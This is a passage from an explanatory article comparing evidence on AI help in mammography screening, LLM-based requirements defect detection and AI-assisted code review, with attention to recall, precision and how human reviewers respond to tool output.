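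In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8% of the total). That is a good result by most standards, but AI advice can also lead a doctor to abandon a better answer.

The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI's. When the AI saw only the case, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases. This rose to 48% when the doctor had pasted in an answer first, even though the AI was instructed to disregard it. A reviewer who shows an LLM their own findings and asks for a second opinion may therefore get many of the same findings back. A requirements team that wants independent reports should run the tool on the document alone.

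Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That should make the average benefit larger, though it may not help people catch the mistakes that remain.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for relying on AI comes from MASAI, a trial in the Swedish national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read it.

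The AI examined each scan first and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so every scan had at least one human reader. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found more cancers (6.4 per thousand women, against 5.0), according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper. The panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

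The procedure could find more cancers and still be unsafe if the extra ones were harmless or easy to detect while dangerous ones were missed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 in the standard group (roughly 93).

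ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial's designers had set out to test something more modest, namely whether AI made the rate worse by 20% or more. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the procedure passed, though not by much. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that is unlikely to be chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

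The number of cancers found would have been misleading on its own. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per thousand, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. The expert panel believes that finding them early was a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused trouble. Similarly, if a new tool doubles the number of defects a requirements team logs, the team can't tell from the count alone how many would ever have mattered.

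Interval cancers are an imperfect measure too, because many of them are not mistakes by the reader. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in 37 (31%). Randomisation removes most of this problem, since cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups.

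MASAI is still good evidence that AI can replace a second expert on most scans. It doesn't show what would happen with no human reader. It also enrolled women for 20 months, which is too short a period to show whether radiologists slowly lose skill, as endoscopists working with AI appear to have done.

### What a requirements review can copy

Better software partly explains the difference between CAD and MASAI. CAD put many marks on healthy scans and missed most of the cancers that people also found hard to detect. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which surfaced later. It would therefore have left more than half of the interval cancers among the scans assigned to a single reader, so it was important that someone still read those scans.

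Reading order alone does not explain these results. Alberdi's readers were told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, and they still did badly on unmarked cancers. In MASAI, the AI went first and the result was good. Still, searching first seems safer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people looking for rare cancers missed fewer overall when they searched the scan before seeing the computer's marks. They did slightly worse on cancers the computer had marked correctly, missing 11% instead of 6%. A requirements team can copy this with little effort by holding back the tool's report until each reviewer has handed in a list.

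The division of labour matters more. MASAI removed the second radiologist but kept the first, who had the same training and looked at the whole scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an even more cautious arrangement in another study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results, and any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone.

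A requirements review could keep one full human search and use a tool to choose which parts get a second. But requirements reviewers, unlike two radiologists, are not interchangeable, and nobody else on the pump's team could do the nurse's part. The MASAI model supports dropping one nurse from a review that has two, but not dropping the only nurse.

A risk score used to allocate readers can also miss defects that don't show in a document's wording. A cancer that shows on a mammogram changes the image, so software can learn what to look for. But the pump's alarm requirement would look sound once somebody had replaced "promptly" with "within two seconds", so a tool that scored it on its wording would put it in the group that gets the least attention. An LLM that considers how people will use the pump might give it a higher risk score, but a company would need evidence of that before assigning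 fewer readers to any part of the document.

MASAI's lead author, quoted in AJMC (2026), suggested that radiologists could use the time the tool saves for other clinical tasks and so shorten waiting times. That is reasonable when a trial has shown that the remaining reading is good enough. A company that moves its nurse to other work based on a tool's sales figures has not established this.

Requirements reviews are furthest from meeting the condition that outcomes be measured. In cancer screening, a biopsy settles whether a suspicious area is cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that the reader missed. Even with both checks and over 100,000 women, the Swedish researchers could only just rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. A pump maker has one specification, so it cannot split it between two review methods and compare the outcomes after two years. If a patient is harmed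 behind a closed door, investigators may blame the staffing or the building, and may never record the defect in the requirement. Planting known defects in a document shows which ones reviewers miss, much as a biopsy shows whether a reader was right, but it only tests for the kinds of defect that somebody has thought to plant.

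## How many requirements defects do AI checks find, and how many do they leave?

An automated check has to compare a requirement with something, such as a list of words or a description of the hospital, and this limits which defects it can find.

### What each kind of check can find

The simplest checks, which date back to the 1990s, compare the text with suspect words and grammatical patterns. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) describes an early one called ARM, which searched for vague, weak and subjective expressions, and a later one called QuARS, which also analysed sentence structure. Such a check will always report "promptly" in the pump's alarm requirement, but it will also report many harmless words. *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* gives two examples from the car maker Mercedes-Benz, both of which a word list would report.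 One requirement has the car make emergency calls at "certain" crash levels, which is a defect because the text doesn't define the levels. The other sends an alarm to the "appropriate" audio output for the selected passengers, which is clear enough in context.

A trained classifier learns from examples to tell defective requirements from sound ones. Engineers label several hundred requirements, and training adjusts the software (often a small language model called BERT) until it mostly reproduces their labels. The classifier can use context, but it learns only the kinds of defect the engineers labelled, and it usually needs retraining for a different industry.

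An LLM can start checking requirements without labelled examples. The user gives it a requirement and definitions from a published standard, and asks whether the requirement meets them. The definitions usually come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, or from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Under both, a requirement should be necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular (one thing per statement), feasible, verifiable, correct, and written in the agreed form. Some of these can't be judged from the wording alone. Correctness, for example, means that the requirement accurately represents the need behind it.

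Some tools therefore also give the LLM other project documents, so it can compare requirements with each other and with a description of how people will use the system. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that looks for car requirements that depend on one another, so that engineers can focus on a smaller set of related requirements.

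Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, combine an LLM with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. They tested this on safety requirements for haemodialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The LLM translates each requirement into formal logic several times. If the translations aren't logically equivalent, the requirement is probably ambiguous. The solver then looks for contradictions. In the pump's specification, it could show that "stop the infusion" conflicts with the rule to keep a trickle of fluid running after a dose if the line blocks during that trickle, but not which rule should take priority.

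A contradiction found like this is certain only if the translation is right. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tried translating real aerospace requirements and found that the most common failures came from ambiguity or missing context. The text did not state when an action should happen because the engineers had relied on knowledge they shared with their readers.

### Missing requirements and wrong assumptions

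Suppose the pump's specification also requires the battery to run the pump for 30 minutes. This requirement is precise and easy to test, but it is wrong if patients at the hospital often spend 50 minutes away from a socket when they go for a scan. Word lists and classifiers have nothing to compare the 30 minutes with. An LLM might flag the figure as too low, since its training data may include examples of longer trips. But it can't check the figure against trips at this hospital without a document that gives their length, and if that document also gives 30 minutes, the check will confirm the mistake.

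A missing requirement is a different problem because there is no sentence to mark. An LLM trained on many descriptions of hospital alarms might well propose alerting the nurses' station. It is uncertain how often it would, and studies in related fields give some reason to doubt that it would do so reliably.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether LLMs notice when a doctor's note leaves out a fact from the consultation. It used 500 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair missing a fact that the other contained. Rewording the instructions, changing the scope of the criterion and taking votes did not make detection good enough to use. Letting the models reason for longer helped, but they remained worse at noticing absences. Listing the facts in the consultation transcript and checking the note for each one worked.

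A requirements team can use this method when it has a list to check against. For example, it can ask an LLM which requirement controls each hazard in the project's hazard log. This check would find the closed door problem only if somebody had already entered "nobody hears the alarm" in the log.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in programming. Models that were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. The models had to answer in one go, without reasoning first, so these figures may understate their ability. Chen and colleagues also explain that omissions are hard to audit because finding a missing item requires the same work as writing the list, whereas a reviewer can challenge a wrong item by looking at it.

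Singh and colleagues built HiddenLens to find unstated assumptions in requirements. They define a hidden assumption as anything a competent software architect would need to assume to build the requirement correctly, but that the requirement doesn't state. In their evaluation, HiddenLens found 78% of the hidden assumptions (recall), and 81% of the assumptions it flagged were correct (precision).

This is encouraging, but the assumptions are often close to the wording. The program picks out the words with the most unresolved meaning and asks an LLM what assumptions lie behind each one. For instance, "quickly" leaves the number of seconds unstated. If someone had already changed "promptly" to "within two seconds" in the alarm requirement, the program would have little to start from. The definition also refers to what a software architect would need to assume, and an architect may never have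 worked on a ward with closed doors. The 312 requirements that Singh and colleagues released are also synthetic, and may be easier than real ones.

### How accurate the checks are on wording

AI checks do best on wording defects. In the Mercedes-Benz test, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap LLM, found over 98% of the defects involving weak words in 1,266 requirements that the company's own testers had labelled. After the researchers gave it 20 labelled examples with explanations, it found 97% of the defects, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 57% to 68%. A BERT classifier trained on 320 examples found 80% of the defects, and 64% of its flags were correct.

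The LLM's recall was so high partly because it flagged so many requirements as defective. Half of the requirements in the test were defective, so a tool that flagged every requirement would have had 100% recall and 50% precision. The published figures imply that the LLM, when it was given no examples, also flagged about 74% of the harmless requirements.

Adding examples to the prompt also helped with other companies' requirements. *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs* (Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) found that ten relevant examples improved the detection of ambiguous requirements by an average of 20.2% across three industrial datasets. Eight industry experts rated the models' explanations 3.84 out of 5 on average.

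A tool's measured recall can easily make it look better than it is. In *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024), people with a software background judged two sets of requirements, and the model Llama 2 then judged the same ones. On a smart-home project with 63 requirements, Llama 2 had a recall of 74% and a precision of 13%. But it answered "flawed" in about 60% of its judgements, so flagging at random at the same rate would have found about 60% of the flaws. When the participants judged again after seeing the model's answers, its measured recall rose to 100%, only because they had moved towards its answers. A company that tests a tool should therefore have its experts finish their list of defects before they see the tool's.

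### How accurate the checks are on the INCOSE criteria

Two 2026 studies compared AI with experts on the INCOSE criteria, which cover more than wording. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, Levy, Winokur and colleagues surveyed 21 systems engineers about 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical equipment. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, matched the engineers' judgements 85% of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 matched them less than half the time.

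The 85% figure is hard to interpret. The engineers disagreed so much that no fixed set of answers could have matched more than about 69% of their individual verdicts. The figure may instead describe agreement with the majority verdict, since matching it on 17 of the 20 requirements would give 85%. But the majority rejected 18 of the 20, so a tool that rejected every requirement would have scored 90%.

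*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test. Three reviewers, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on the defects in 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. The researchers then gave ten models the same requirements, with a description of the problem and of how astronauts would use the arm, and ran each model a hundred times. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33% of the defects, with a precision of 48%. Its worst run found 13% and its best 50%. GPT-5 found the largest share, a median of 47%, but raised about twice as many false alarms.

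The percentages in the study imply that there were 30 defects. Ten were departures from a standard way of writing requirements, which are seldom dangerous. Four were ambiguities, and Claude Opus 4.7 typically found two of them. There seems to have been only one unnecessary requirement, which the model missed in all of its hundred runs. Nine requirements did not accurately represent the need behind them. The most worrying result is that the model found at most one of these nine in any run, although its prompt described the need. These are the defects most like the pump's 30-minute battery. Running the tool again and pooling the reports would probably not help much with them, just as adding more teams of programmers would not help with a fault that none of them can find.

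Shefa and colleagues scored strictly. If a model flagged a real problem but filed it under "complete" instead of "correct", they would have counted both a miss and a false alarm. This may have happened fairly often, since Levy and colleagues found that AI and engineers often agreed that a requirement needed revising but gave different reasons. Shefa and colleagues also used a plain prompt with no examples, and a tailored one would probably do better.

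A recall of 33% is not clearly worse than what people achieve. Porter and Votta's teams found 21% when they read in the ordinary way, and the median inspection found 30%. This comparison is loose because the documents and defects were different. A fair test would compare the 33% with the share of the 30 defects that each reviewer found alone, before the three discussed their answers.

Shefa and colleagues repeated the test on 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes for a device to help wheelchair users reach books. These had more obvious faults, and the models found more of them:

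| Model | Released | Median recall, space station | Median recall, students' requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 53% |

The study concludes that newer models are not reliably better at this task. The GPT results support this, although with only 30 defects in the test, a gap of ten percentage points is just three defects. The Claude models, however, improved from 3% to 33% in eight months. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may already be too low for the best current models.

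No published test appears to measure how many defects AI models from 2026 find in the requirements of a safety-critical system. Of these studies, the one on the robotic arm comes closest, but its requirements were not chosen for their relevance to safety.

### How accurate AI is in hazard analysis

Safety requirements come from hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and how much protection is needed. If they underestimate a hazard, the requirements to control it may be too weak or missing.

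Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, engineers rate each hazardous event on its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest. Events that need none of these levels get the rating "QM", for ordinary quality management.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real car projects. The models were good at naming who was at risk, but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for describing how a malfunction would lead to an accident in the given situation. They often left out details such as a slippery road or the distance to the car ahead.

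The models also did badly at assigning safety levels. The best score was 0.261 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules with no AI scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The most dangerous error is rating an event as QM when it needs a safety level, because the engineers may then write no special requirement for it. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9% of cases that experts had rated A, B or C. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, which often helps LLMs with other problems, the rate rose to 41.0%.

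Models also sometimes rated events as too dangerous. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 kilometres per hour as a person crossed the road 33 metres ahead. The experts thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and gave the event level B. The model treated it as nearly uncontrollable and gave it the stricter level D. That error would cost money but would not make the car less safe.

In every case, the prompt named the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. The test therefore shows how well models assess a hazard that somebody has already identified, but not whether they would think of one that is missing from the list.

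### Why recall matters more than precision

Every check trades recall against precision to some extent, since a tool that reports more suspected defects catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms. Berry argues that when defects are rare and costly, a buyer should accept low precision to get high recall. A reviewer can reject a false report by looking at one requirement, but finding a defect the tool missed means reading everything the tool did not report.

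Low precision is tolerable as long as the list of reports stays much shorter than the document. Berry's formula for its length, which gave 15% of the document for the pump, follows from the definitions of recall (*R*) and precision (*P*). If a share λ of the *N* requirements is defective, the tool finds *R*λ*N* defects. These make up a share *P* of its reports, so the total number of reports is *R*λ*N*/*P*. Dividing by *N* gives the share of the document that the tool flags:

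share flagged = λ × *R* ÷ *P*

If a specification has 1,000 requirements and 50 are defective, a tool with 80% recall and 50% precision would flag 8% of them (0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50), or 80 requirements. Of those, 40 would be defective. The other ten defects would be among the 920 requirements the tool did not flag, about one in every 92, and a reviewer who checked only the flagged requirements would miss all ten, even if they judged every flag correctly.

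Any missing requirements come on top of these ten, since they are not among the 1,000.

The formula also shows that a tool with very low precision can be useful. Berry cites a published test of a tool that looked for links between requirements and parts of a design. Its precision was 1.5%, so about 65 of every 66 links it proposed were wrong. But only 0.7% of all possible pairs were real links, and the tool found 97% of those while letting people skip more than half of the pairs.

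Researchers usually rank tools by F1, which combines recall and precision with equal weight: F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). Berry gives a pair of tools for which this picks the wrong one. For the specification with 50 defects among 1,000 requirements, they would compare like this:

| | Tool with 100% recall, 50% precision | Tool with 90% recall, 70% precision |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 67% | 79% |
| Reports to vet | 100 | 64 |
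| False reports | 50 | 19 |
| Defects left | 0 | 5 |

The tool that misses five defects has the higher F1 score. It gives the reviewer 36 fewer reports to check, but finding the five missed defects requires reading 936 requirements.

A weighted version of the measure treats recall as β times as important as precision:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*)

The ranking of these two tools reverses once β is above about 2.3. In 2017 Berry proposed setting β to the time a person needs to find a real item by reading, divided by the time needed to reject a false report. Data from one tool for finding ambiguities gave a ratio of 8.7, and estimates for finding links between documents ranged from about 10 to over 70. At any of these values, the tool with perfect recall is the better choice.

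Berry's argument is strongest when vetting is quick and accurate, but vetting may become less accurate when a tool's precision is very low. If 1% of requirements are defective and the reviewer is willing to vet a fifth of the document, the formula allows a tool with perfect recall to have a precision of only 5%, so 19 of every 20 reports would be false. The reviewer would again be looking for rare defects, and would be tempted to dismiss real ones, as people are in other searches for rare targets. The formula doesn't count the real defects that vetters dismiss by mistake.

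### Why a measured recall may not hold on a new project

When a company buys a tool with "80% recall", that figure comes from someone else's document, and the defects in the company's own may be harder to find. GPT-5's recall was 61% on the students' requirements and 47% on the space station requirements, which an experienced group had written. Its precision fell from 97% to 39%. A mature safety specification is more like the space station document, because its authors have usually removed the obvious faults.

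Precision also depends on how common defects are. The Mercedes-Benz test was designed so that half the requirements were defective. Given 20 examples, the LLM had a precision of 68% and flagged roughly 46% of the harmless requirements. With the same error rates on a set where only 5% of requirements were defective, its precision would be about 10%, and it would flag almost half the set. A buyer who put the published 68% into Berry's formula would expect to vet only about 7% of it. The LLM might do better in practice, since the researchers note that they deliberately included many difficult cases in the test.

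Companies also disagree about what counts as a defect, as do experts within the same company. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, the share of engineers who found something wrong with a requirement ranged from 10% to 84%. A tool that matches one group's labels may miss problems that matter to another group. If the experts who prepared the test overlooked a defect, a tool's score won't drop when it overlooks the same defect.

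Some tests may be too easy because the model's training data included the answers. Researchers often use public collections of requirements, which may have been in that data. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* avoided this problem by including private aerospace requirements, and a company can do the same with one of its own old specifications.

Even a good test gives only a rough estimate of a tool's recall if it contains few defects. If a tool finds 40 out of 50, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. At those rates, it would miss between about six and 16 defects in a new specification that contains 50.

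Suppliers also update the models behind their tools, so a recall figure measured in spring may describe a model that the tool no longer uses by autumn. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard analysis method to AI safety tools themselves, and the hazards it finds include unlogged model calls and results that come from different model versions.

Results vary between runs even with the same model and instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 found four of the 30 defects in its worst run and 15 in its best. Lowering the setting that controls randomness did not make a similar model, GPT-5.4, noticeably more consistent. A reviewer who runs the tool only once cannot tell from its reports whether the run was a good one.

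## Do people review requirements and code better with AI help?

A tool that finds 47% of the defects in a document doesn't help if people find fewer defects with it than without it, so Berry wanted tests to compare people with and without a tool. Researchers have run few such tests on requirements but more on program code, where AI review is now part of daily work.

### Students with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Broccia and colleagues asked 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence to inspect the requirements for two simple video games. The Arkanoid document had 40 requirements and 21 known flaws, and the Snake document had 39 and 19. All the flaws were smells, such as weak verbs and contradictory numbers. The students had attended a lesson on inspection and writing prompts, and they had a sheet of definitions and examples. They marked each flaw they found in a spreadsheet and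 noted whether it was likely to cause a misunderstanding. They had no time limit.

Seventeen students inspected Arkanoid without ChatGPT and, a week later, Snake with it. The other 17 used ChatGPT for Arkanoid and worked alone on Snake. In this crossover design, everyone works both with and without ChatGPT, so it doesn't matter much if one group has better inspectors.

The students detected flaws less accurately with ChatGPT. Their F1 scores were about 8% lower (apparently eight points on a 0-to-100 scale). ChatGPT did not save them time, and it made no difference to how well they judged the seriousness of the flaws they found.

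The size of the drop is uncertain. Each average has a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, and the two intervals overlap. The difference could still be real, but the paper doesn't report an interval for the difference itself.

It is also unclear what went wrong. A student's F1 score falls with every missed flaw and every sound requirement marked as flawed, but missed flaws matter more for safety. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students left part of the search to ChatGPT, which would have made them miss flaws. But students may instead have accepted false alarms from ChatGPT, like those in the Mercedes-Benz test, which would have lowered their scores even if they missed no additional flaws. The paper doesn't include a score for ChatGPT working alone, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

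Both groups did better in the second session. According to the model, students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, and those who started with it improved by about 7% (6% in the paper's own summary). Broccia and colleagues conclude that people may learn inspection more slowly if they rely on an LLM early.

That is plausible, but the design cannot cleanly separate slower learning from the direct effect of having ChatGPT. The first group gained ChatGPT in the second session, while the second group lost it. Suppose ChatGPT lowers everyone's scores by eight points, and learning between sessions raises the first group's scores by 12 points and the second group's by seven. The first group's scores would then rise by four points (12 − 8) and the second group's by 15 (7 + 8). But the scores would rise by the same amounts if learning added 9.5 points in both groups and ChatGPT lowered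 scores by 5.5, or if ChatGPT had no direct effect and students learned far more by starting with it. With only two groups and two sessions, the averages fit all three explanations, and the choice between them depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Everyone also inspected Arkanoid first, so some of the improvement may mean that Snake was easier.

The participants were novices who worked on short documents with at most one flaw per requirement, and they rated their own English at 3.5 out of 5 on average. Professionals might use ChatGPT more selectively. But it might also lower their accuracy more, as computer-aided detection seemed to do for the most skilled readers of mammograms. The result is worrying because it concerns flaws in wording, which LLMs are best at finding. If help from an LLM lowers accuracy there, we can't assume that it raises accuracy on missing conditions.

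An older experiment was more hopeful. *Using tools to assist identification of non-requirements in requirements specifications* (Winkler and Vogelsang, 2018) studied a neural network that picks out text in a specification that isn't a requirement, such as background explanation. One group of students did the task with the tool and another did it without. The experiment found that such a tool may help people if it is accurate enough.

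### Correcting a machine's trace matrix

A series of experiments on trace matrices shows that an accurate tool does not guarantee an accurate final document. A trace matrix is a table that links one set of project documents to another. For the infusion pump, it might have a row for each requirement and a column for each test, with a mark wherever a test checks a requirement. An empty row means nobody has planned a test for that requirement.

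Filling in the table by hand requires comparing every requirement with every test, so engineers use software to propose the links. A person checks the proposed links and should also search for any that the software missed. Tracing requires the same two activities as looking for defects, although the jobs are different.

*On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) reported on 84 students at two American universities. Each had about an hour to correct a matrix of links between the requirements and tests for a small code-formatting program. The program had 32 requirements and 17 tests, which makes 544 possible links, and the researchers had agreed that 23 of them were real. They chose starting matrices that were good or bad in known ways, counting below 50% as "low" and above 50% as "high". They scored the results on F2, which combines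 precision and recall and gives recall more weight.

| Starting matrix | Students | Average recall, start to finish | Average precision, start to finish | Average F2, start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 31% to 65% | 26% to 64% | 29% to 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 72% to 61% | 32% to 53% | 51% to 58% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 29% to 53% | 76% to 61% | 40% to 51% |
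| High precision, high recall | 34 | 72% to 64% | 75% to 73% | 72% to 65% |

Students who received the worst matrices improved them by 35 points, while those who received the best made them seven points worse. By the end, the four groups did not differ significantly in recall or F2. The students seem to have largely rebuilt the matrices using their own judgement, which was about equally good whichever matrix they started with. Bad matrices had more room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the good ones got worse, since students could have returned them unchanged.

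This is evidence against human vetting as much as against the software. On average, a company that received the best matrices would have got better results by accepting them unchanged. But it would have needed to know that they were good. A company that accepted the worst matrices unchecked would have missed more than two-thirds of the real links.

The students who started with matrices of low precision and high recall were using the kind of tool that Berry recommends. They removed many false links but also lost about 15% of the real links they had been given. Students whose matrices had high precision and high recall lost about 10%.

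Losses like these would narrow the gap between the two tools compared earlier for a specification with 50 defects. The tool with perfect recall left no defects before vetting, and its rival left five. If vetters discarded 15% of the first tool's real reports and 10% of the second's, the first would leave between seven and eight defects and the second between nine and ten. Perfect recall would still be better, but by about two defects instead of five. (This is only a rough guide, because people may not judge defects in the same way as links.)

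After the task, 14 students reported that they had vetted all or almost all of the proposed links. Their recall fell by 24 points on average, and they finished with 45% of the real links. The 62 who had vetted less gained five points on average and finished with 65%. Most of the heavy vetters had started with fairly high recall and so had more to lose, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Dekhtyar and colleagues report that the heavy vetters did almost nothing but vet, and rejected many real links.

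The data don't show that searching is why the others did better. Students who reported putting more effort into searching for missing links did not do significantly better than those who reported less, and neither did students with more experience or confidence. The students provided all of these ratings themselves, and they received course credit regardless of the quality of their work.

None of the 84 students found all 23 links, but each link was found by at least one of them. Different students missed different links, just as separate inspection teams missed different faults in requirements.

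No group in the experiment built a matrix from scratch, so the results show how people respond to better or worse machine output, but not whether they would have done better without it.

Later work looked for the habits behind the bad decisions. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, describe activity logs in which people tended to be wrong when they took unusually long on a link or reversed an earlier decision. Broccia's students also scored lower when they took longer. Telling reviewers to hurry because of this would be a mistake, since hard cases take longer and weaker inspectors may work more slowly.

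Chitre and colleagues also piloted software that displayed a warning whenever someone showed either habit. The nine people with warnings finished with an average recall of 96%, compared with 78% for the five without. But several people in the second group had dropped out, and the figures are not quite consistent. Everyone started from the same matrix, yet the group with the lower final recall reportedly gained more real links. The idea deserves a proper trial, which the researchers were planning.

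### Professional developers with an AI's review

In most software companies, a colleague reads each change to a program before it is accepted and comments on any problems. This is called code review, a lighter process that grew out of Fagan's inspections. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI's comments affect code review. Of the experiments with professionals, theirs is the closest parallel to a requirements review.

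The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working as developers at the time. They did 72 reviews of small programs of up to 528 lines. The researchers had planted between one and seven problems in each program, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. For a third of the reviews, developers had no review to start from. For another third, they started with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it came from an AI.

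| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken, on average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported, and their reviews grew longer. But they found no more of the planted problems than developers without AI. GPT-4 had already found 42% of those on average, so the developers added few of their own. The additional problems GPT-4 reported were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave them an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. One planted error that GPT-4 missed was in a function that should have converted numbers to hexadecimal (base 16)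 but used base 8.

GPT-4's review also affected where people looked. Developers without AI commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly near the places it mentioned. Their reviews of the same program were therefore more alike, which reduces the benefit of having more than one reviewer.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The best estimate is that GPT-4's review did not change the odds of finding a planted problem, but the data are also compatible with anything from halving the odds to doubling them. The longer times could also be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues therefore showed that GPT-4 gave reviewers no large benefit, but not that it was useless to them.

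The most favourable result for AI came from giving developers reviews that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly everything on the list, so they found nearly all the planted problems. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably list more of the serious problems. AI reviews are unlikely to save companies time, though. Developers took almost an hour to work through even a perfect list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

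In both conditions with an AI review, the developers' findings depended heavily on what the list contained. This works well for defects that a tool can find, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a reviewer who had worked through such a list for the pump would then think of the closed door.

A list can prompt people to look further. Tufano and colleagues mention an 85-person experiment by Spadini and others in which seeing comments from an earlier review helped people find some types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

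### AI code review in companies

Field studies cover far more reviews than these experiments and use real code. But nobody knows how many defects that code contained, so the studies measure time, opinions, or how often developers act on a comment.

The clearest benefit was at the Indian online pharmacy TATA 1mg, which tested an AI review assistant in a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that the assistant shortened reviews significantly. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) and 40% per line of code. However, reviews had been taking 82 hours on average, and most of that must have been waiting, so the assistant may have got changes moving sooner without altering how people read them. Reviewers also finish sooner when they search less for defects, so the time saving is a benefit only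 if they find as many as before.

Another company had the opposite experience. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of an AI's comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that developers resolved 73.8% of the comments. A high share doesn't show that the comments were important, since developers in Tufano's study kept 89% of GPT-4's reports and still found no more of the planted problems.

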